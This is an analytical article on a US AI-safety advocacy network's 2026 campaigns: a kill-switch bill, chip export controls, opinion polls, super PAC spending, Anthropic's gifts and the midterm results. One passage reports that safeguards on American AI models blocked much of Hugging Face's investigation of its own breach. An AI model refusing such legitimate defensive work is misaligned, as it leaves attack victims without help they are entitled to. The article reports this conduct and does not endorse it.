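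Trump does not appear to have answered publicly, but other officials took up the case. On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General's office announced that 15 states wanted answers from OpenAI (*Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Senator Josh Hawley later opened his own inquiry and, as CyberScoop reported, accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report.

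ARI also endorsed the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability. "Advanced AI models should never be deployed without a reliable off switch," Carson said.

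It is less clear when the government could give that order. MacKenzie, in *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, describes a power to act after a serious incident, while Lieu's office describes a much broader power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm. An off switch also helps only once somebody notices the problem, and the Iowa attorney general says the attack on Hugging Face went on for days. This is a reason to want the incident reports and examiners in ARI's plan as well.

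Even without such a law, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive on June 12 that led Anthropic to take its two most powerful models offline. Lieu calls this use of export law "a blunt trade instrument never designed for AI emergencies."

### Chips as leverage

ARI wants the government to use export controls for something closer to their usual purpose, keeping the best AI chips out of China. Training and running frontier models takes enormous numbers of these chips, and American companies design the best ones. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, David Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, put Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of the best from China's Huawei. He thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. (Feith is an ally of Carson's on this issue and has signed a letter with him.)

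Carson's first big target was the H20, a chip Nvidia designed to stay within the limits on sales to China. On April 11, 2025, after Chinese companies had ordered about $16 billion worth, he wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to restrict the chip. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) said in the letter that the H20 was better than the banned H100 at inference (running a trained model). The department restricted the H20 four days later, and MacKenzie welcomed the decision in *ARI Applauds Decision to Restrict H20s*. The letter probably made little difference, since it cited earlier signs that the administration already meant to restrict the chip.

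The administration allowed H20 sales again in July and approved the more powerful H200 in December, as Feith recounts. Carson and 19 others, many of them former security officials, protested the July decision in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). They argued that China's military would end up using the chips and that each H20 took parts and factory capacity away from chips for American buyers.

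The two letters are hard to reconcile. In April, Carson told the administration that restricting chips would give it "additional leverage" in trade talks. In July, he and his co-signers wrote, "This is not a question of trade." But restrictions give the government leverage only if it is prepared to allow sales in the end. Trump did allow H200 sales to China, with a 25 percent fee on the exporters, as 3DTested's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes. Carson's April argument makes that deal harder to criticize.

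In September 2025, Carson and Oren Cass, founder of the conservative think tank American Compass, wrote to the Senate in support of the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. Nvidia said there was no real shortage. In their letter, Carson and Cass quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors that "everything's sold out," and added that if chips were plentiful, the bill would cost Nvidia nothing (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025).

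That is a good reply to Nvidia, but it shows a weakness in the bill. If chips were plentiful, the bill would not have kept them from China either. The shortage was also open to question. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* quotes Microsoft's finance chief saying the company had been short of space and power rather than chips.

The White House pressed lawmakers to drop the measure, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), and Congress left it out of that year's defense bill. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026), who sponsored the measure, says the administration still built the measure's core principles into its January 2026 rule on H200 sales.

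ARI has since endorsed four more bills. The House committee votes below come from American Compass, and all of them took place in 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Put the ban on selling China the most advanced chips into law and set conditions on sales of other advanced chips | House committee, 42–2 |
| Chip Security Act | Require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location | House committee, 42–0 |
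| MATCH Act | Press allies to match American limits on chipmaking equipment | House committee, 36–8 |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Pay people who report smuggling | Passed the Senate unanimously |

### Lost sales, Chinese self-reliance and smuggling

Nvidia responds that the United States gains more when the world depends on its chips. "America wins when U.S. technology sets the global standard," a spokesperson said in Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Ask Nvidia CEO to Uphold US Export Controls During China Trip* (2025). Huang says he supports export controls, but The Business Standard's *Nvidia chief courts Republicans amid debate over accelerating AI competition* reports that he thinks offering China only weaker chips drives buyers away without slowing Beijing. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Say no to veto* adds that lost sales mean less money for research and that a ban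 would speed up China's own chip industry.

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Security Leaders Urge Commerce to Restrict H20s*, Cass replied that American executives had long expected technology transfers to secure them a lasting place in China and "were duped." On this view, China will build its own chips whatever Nvidia sells it. Beijing's behavior gives this some support, since Lawfare notes that China has both approved and limited imports of the chips in question. ARI's practical answer is the MATCH Act, because China can't easily replace Nvidia without the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia loses little revenue as long as American buyers will take every chip it makes, though this argument weakens if supply catches up with demand.

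Smuggling is a more direct reason to doubt that the controls work. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites an estimate that smugglers moved 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. On December 3, 2026, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

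Smuggling on that scale is serious, but it doesn't make the controls pointless. Chinese companies' H20 orders in early 2025 alone were worth more than twice the estimate for everything smuggled in 2024, so legal sales could supply far more. ARI's response is better enforcement. Besides location checks and rewards for informants, it supports a $215 million budget increase for the bureau that enforces the controls, according to Rocco, in *ARI Applauds Committee Passage of Key Bills Targeting AI Chip Exports*. (The release says the public strongly supports this, but the poll results it cites are about AI weapons and surveillance.)

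Location checks would do nothing about remote access, in which a Chinese company rents computing power from a data center abroad. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) calls this "a path of least resistance" around the limits on physical chips.

### Safety rules and the race with China

Carson presents chip limits and safety rules as parts of one program. He told Roll Call that he wants politicians who would keep the best chips from China and put "reasonable guardrails" on AI. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance* (Rocco), he compares AI companies to banks and carmakers, which innovate under federal rules. But his three letters on chips from 2025 never mention misalignment or loss of control. They make a case about China, and many people with no interest in AI safety signed them.

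The two goals are compatible if the chip limits keep China far enough behind that American developers can stop and test without losing their lead. A few weeks of testing would matter little with a lead of a year or more, but a great deal with a lead of two months. Carson hasn't said how large a lead his safety rules would require.

There is already some evidence that interruptions help Chinese companies. In a letter published by the Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026), senators say that one Chinese AI lab's share price roughly doubled after the government suspended Anthropic's models in June. They also say that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate its own breach because safeguards on American models blocked much of the work.

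The senators objected to the suspension mostly because nobody could predict it. ARI's plan would help by setting criteria in advance, but it would do less about the refusals. Hacking is one of the five dangers in the plan, so strict standards could make American models even more reluctant to help the victims of an attack.

A lead over China would also not make an American model safe. If the main danger is a misaligned system, it matters less which country builds it, and talk of a race gives companies a reason to resist the delays that ARI wants. ARI seems to recognize part of this problem. On the news page that carries its *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the group also applauds reports that the American and Chinese governments will hold talks on AI safety.

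### The controls in December 2026

Nvidia still cannot sell China its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, but the Commerce Department considers H200 sales case by case. Congress is close to writing the Blackwell ban into law. On December 3, the day of Huang's hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH acts to the annual defense bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed to add the measures to the bill, which Congress has yet to pass.

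The ban would last at least 18 months, down from two years in an earlier version, according to a July news item that the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) republished. It would still allow licensed sales of the H200, so China could buy a more powerful chip than the one Carson tried to block in 2025.

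## Opinion polls, super PACs and the 2026 elections

ARI commissions opinion polls to persuade politicians that rules on AI are popular. Public First Action, the nonprofit that Carson heads and founded with Chris Stewart, pays through its super PACs for ads supporting candidates who favor such rules. Carson wants members of Congress to stop fearing that a vote to regulate AI will bring millions of dollars in attack ads at the next election.

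### Three polls for ARI

In July 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 2,202 registered voters for ARI, with a margin of error of two percentage points. It asked which of three statements about data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, came closest to their view. The results, with the statements slightly shortened, come from Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026).

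| Statement | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Data centers bring important benefits, and communities should support building them | 14% |
| Data centers bring benefits but should have to disclose their energy use and follow stronger rules protecting residents | 42% |
| The costs outweigh the benefits, and communities should limit construction | 29% |
| Not sure | 15% |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Data Center National Polling* (2026) adds the 42 percent and the 29 percent to get a headline figure of 71 percent who want stronger rules or limits on construction. But someone who chose stronger rules might welcome a well-run data center that someone who chose limits would try to block.

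ARI favors rules over bans, and so did most respondents to another question in the poll, with 57 percent choosing "clear rules" and 23 percent choosing a moratorium on all new data centers. The question described the rules as providing community input, money for public benefits and protection from higher electric bills, and it mentioned no drawbacks to them.

Carson went a little beyond the results. *New Poll*, Justice's press release, quotes him as saying that Americans' "biggest concern" about data centers is "being shut out of the conversation." But 53 percent were very concerned about electricity bills, compared with 50 percent for deals made without public input. The question about those deals ended with a loaded phrase, "sidelining voters who deserve a say." The phrase made almost no difference, since 48 percent were very concerned when Morning Consult asked about the same worry in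 neutral words.

ARI's other polls deal more directly with AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Poll* reports an earlier Morning Consult survey of more than 2,000 registered voters, in which over three quarters thought it likely that foreign actors would use AI to harm the United States. In a poll clearly aimed at the White House, which was then considering an executive order on AI oversight, ARI found strong support among Republican voters for security testing and independent audits of advanced systems. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* stressed that these voters agreed with President Trump and doubted David Sacks's "let them cook" approach.

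### How much voters care

Independent pollsters find the same worry. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI is developing too fast and only 8 percent said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86 percent support independent safety standards for AI companies.

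A sponsor with different aims can get a very different headline, though. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025), commissioned by the technology trade group TechNet, found that 75 percent of voters want a single national AI policy, which is the industry's main argument for overriding state laws. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, since many voters probably want rules that are both strict and the same everywhere. Neither sponsor has a reason to ask whether voters would give up strictness or uniformity if they had to choose.

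None of the questions in ARI's July poll told voters what they might lose under stricter rules. Other pollsters have raised possible downsides, and support for regulating AI in general held up. Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose caution (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that people receptive to the argument that regulation harms innovation still favored all five proposals for domestic rules that the researchers showed them.

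Opinions on data centers are much less settled. The Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, found that support rose by a net 31 points after voters learned that modern data centers recycle their water. ARI's July question, which offered an easy middle answer and did not ask about the respondent's own neighborhood, also made the public look less opposed than other polls did. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026), based on an overlapping survey, reported that 61 percent opposed new data centers in their area, up from 49 percent four months earlier.

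Politicians most need to know whether any of this decides votes. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 42 percent of registered voters in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from Election Day called limiting data center construction very important or their most important issue. That is a large share, but it combines people for whom the issue was one concern among many with people who voted on it. AI Directory's *AI worries rising, not top midterm issue yet*, which summarizes a report in The Verge from earlier in the campaign, says that AI was not among the issues voters raised first. Few people in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better on AI, so neither had an obvious lead.

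These polls also suggest that voters feel most strongly about data centers and jobs, while Carson and ARI's plan for Congress is mostly about how frontier developers test and secure their models. A member of Congress could therefore win over worried voters by opposing a data center in the district without ever voting for a safety standard.

### From donor to advertisement

Public First Action works through three super PACs. According to Citation Needed's *Public First*, an entry in the writer Molly White's tracker of technology money, Carson leads the Democratic one and Stewart the Republican one. The sums below are from *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026), which took them from federal filings the day before the election.

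| Super PAC | Candidates it supports | Received from Public First Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public First | Both parties | $1 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (Carson) | Democrats | $15.4 million |
| Defending Our Values (Stewart) | Republicans | $7.9 million |

Anyone can trace a donation made directly to a super PAC. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own money to Public First. That super PAC raised about $3.4 million in the second quarter and sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Jobs and Democracy then bought advertising for its candidates, especially Alex Bores in New York.

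A gift to the nonprofit, Public First Action, is much harder to trace. Public First Action gives the money to Jobs and Democracy, and the public filing shows only the nonprofit's name. Most of the network's election money took this route.

Public First Action's fundraising total is also far larger than what its super PACs reported. It said it had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. By the eve of the election, it had given the three super PACs $24.3 million. The rest may have gone to staff, public education or issue advertising, or it may be unspent. The public can't tell, because the $80 million is the group's own figure and the super PACs' filings don't cover the nonprofit's other spending.

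The ads often don't mention AI. In Texas, Defending Our Values supported the Republican Carlos De La Cruz, and Jobs and Democracy supported the Democrat Colin Allred. Koltai found that the network's ads supported or opposed Trump depending on the audience, and that the ads for De La Cruz and Allred didn't mention AI. This may be a sensible way to elect allies, but it makes a win harder to read as a mandate for AI rules.

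Leading the Future, the rival network, does much the same on a larger scale. It launched in August 2025 and has raised $125 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, its founders, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. It gave $20 million each to Think Big, which courts Democratic voters, and American Mission, which courts Republicans. Think Big praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA," while American Mission promoted a "MAGA warrior" in Texas. The network has a disclosure problem too. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's finding that it sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks federal disclosure rules.

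The two networks' policies are closer than their competing ads suggest. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) explains that both accept some federal rules and protections for children. They differ most on federal preemption, though even Carson would accept it as part of a comprehensive federal law.

### Anthropic's two gifts

Anthropic is the only large donor to Public First Action that has identified itself. Anthropic (2026) announced a first gift of $20 million on February 12, saying that the group would support public education about AI and promote safeguards. The announcement did not rule out spending on elections, and journalists assumed the money would back candidates. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) reported this, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to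 Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) put it in the headline.

By early July, a spokesman was telling CNBC that the gift could pay only for educating the public about AI policy. On July 21, Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million and wrote that both gifts "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate." The statement is the best evidence of the terms because it comes from the donor and covers both gifts. It does not show whether the first gift carried the condition in February or whether the condition was added later.

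The restriction probably limits election spending less than it appears to. Public First Action had raised at least $60 million from other donors by the end of June, more than it gave the super PACs, so it could keep its promise to Anthropic without cutting its election spending. Using Anthropic's money for educational projects also leaves more of the other donors' money for campaigns.

The restriction doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. Public First can spend Amodei's $1 million for or against candidates, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) pointed out. Citation Needed lists about $3.15 million from Anthropic employees in all, including $999,900 from one researcher and $400,000 from another, Jan Leike. The company also set up a conventional political committee, AnthroPAC, in April. It gives directly to candidates, and employees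 can contribute up to $5,000 a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

### The Alex Bores primary

The networks' biggest fight was over a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who once worked for the software company Palantir, entered the race for New York's 12th Congressional District in October 2025. He had co-sponsored New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future set out to beat him. CNBC reported that the group opposed him largely because he had pushed for a tougher version of the law than the one Governor Hochul signed, which the group supports.

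Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores. Estimates of what Carson's side spent for him differ. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, puts it at about $15 million, while Citation Needed counts $13.2 million, all of it from Jobs and Democracy PAC. The lower figure looks more reliable. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, used federal records to put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, which is what $8.1 million and $13.2 million add up to. (The public radio station WYSU (2026) carried a report that gives more than $29 million, but that covers AI and tech groups in general.)

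Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

The result still encouraged supporters of AI rules. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. "The backlash from their push elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes," Calvin said. Leading the Future did not celebrate, and its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework.

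Some backlash is plausible, and Bores said the spending helped "elevate the issue of AI." But Calvin leaves out the $13.2 million in support for Bores, which could explain much of his rise by itself. Carson's network outspent its rival by more than 60 percent but lost. Citation Needed recorded $23.3 million in election spending by the network across 14 races, and over half of it went to this one.

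It is also unclear whether Leading the Future got what it paid for. The industry kept a well-informed opponent out of Congress, but the seat will go to someone else who wants AI safety rules. Its better hope was to deter other politicians. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, had shown in 2024 that punishing a few critics can make others careful, and Leading the Future copied its method. But legislators will be deterred only if they believe an attack will end their careers, and an unknown assemblyman nearly winning a seat in Congress is weak evidence of that. Carson interpreted the result in his own favor and promised that "no elected official will stand alone when they back AI safeguards."

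The rest of the primary season offers little evidence of either network's power, because a network can build a strong record by backing likely winners, without changing any result. As of early July, 25 of Leading the Future's 28 candidates had won and one had lost. Every candidate Public First Action supported had won except Bores.

### The November results

After the Bores race, both sides became more cautious. They had spent $50.7 million in the primaries, but by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, Sledge found. Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen thought the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with a little over $20 million left.

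Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million, its most in any competitive race, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline." On the same night, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts."

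That claim is partly right. South Carolina voters elected the candidate who used AI as a line of attack, and the ballot measures had very clear results. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had conceded in October that AI money in politics was not working.

But the Republicans Public First supported also did badly. Stan cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. If AI had decided those races, the candidates who favored safeguards should have done better. A national swing against Republicans explains the pattern more simply. Zimmermann (2026) attributes the losses to a rejection of Trump's agenda, the Iran war and rising costs in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*.

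The tally also leaves out safe seats, where Leading the Future put most of its general election money. Many of its candidates presumably won there and will sit in the new Congress, some in the Democratic majority. The ballot measures were about data centers, so the results don't measure how the same voters feel about audits of frontier models.

The election seems to have made the industry's money less of a threat. In the spring, advocacy groups wrote to Democrats urging them to refuse Leading the Future's support, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Candidates who need votes from people angry about data centers now have a practical reason to refuse it.

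### Whose interests the network serves

Critics object that Carson's network is itself an arm of the AI industry. Citation Needed notes the suspicion that Anthropic is using talk of safety to promote policies that would help its business. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz's founders among donors who have together given more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups, which spend on elections without naming their donors. Stokel-Walker reports that Vice President JD Vance said in September that AI executives' calls for regulation felt like a "Trojan horse."

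Anthropic answered the charge when it made its first gift, arguing that good rules would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less," and that transparency requirements should apply only to developers of the most powerful models, which would spare small competitors. This is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic wants to crush startups, but it doesn't cover rivals of Anthropic's own size, which may have spent less on safety and would have more to change. Anthropic also wants limits on chip sales to China, which would hold back its Chinese competitors.

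Still, Anthropic's money does not explain Carson's positions on chips and preemption, which he took before its first gift. The company is paying to spread views he already held. Its funding is more likely to cause problems if the two disagree. If Congress took up a federal law that suited Anthropic but was weaker than ARI's plan, Carson would have to oppose the largest known donor to his electoral operation.

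Carson describes Public First Action's hidden donors as a varied group, and told CNBC that they include employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X. He gave no names or amounts, but the super PACs' filings make this believable, since they show contributions from staff at Google and OpenAI as well as Anthropic. Anthropic's $40 million is less than two fifths of what the nonprofit says it has raised, so most of the money comes from people the public can't identify. This is awkward for Carson, who complained in July about data center companies "negotiating tax subsidies behind closed doors." The law allows the secrecy, and Leading the Future's Delaware companies suggest that the other side is no more open, but Carson could still publish a list of large donors, as ARI already does.

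### A possible presidential run

Politico reported on November 13 that Carson was likely to run for president. It described him as a "blue dog," the name for moderate and conservative Democrats, and said, in a passage Political Wire quoted, that like-minded donor groups were pushing the idea. Carson had told Roll Call in January that he hoped a "Democrat who can win" would run in 2028.

By that standard his own chances look poor. He last won an election in 2002. Stokel-Walker's survey of eight leading possible candidates, published on December 1, omits him but includes Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53 and could claim to have done more for AI safety than any other governor. A campaign might still be worthwhile for Carson if it forced better-known Democrats to take positions on frontier models as well as data centers.

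Running for office would also disrupt the organization Carson has built. A super PAC may not coordinate with a candidate, so he would presumably have to hand Jobs and Democracy PAC to someone else before it could spend money to support him.
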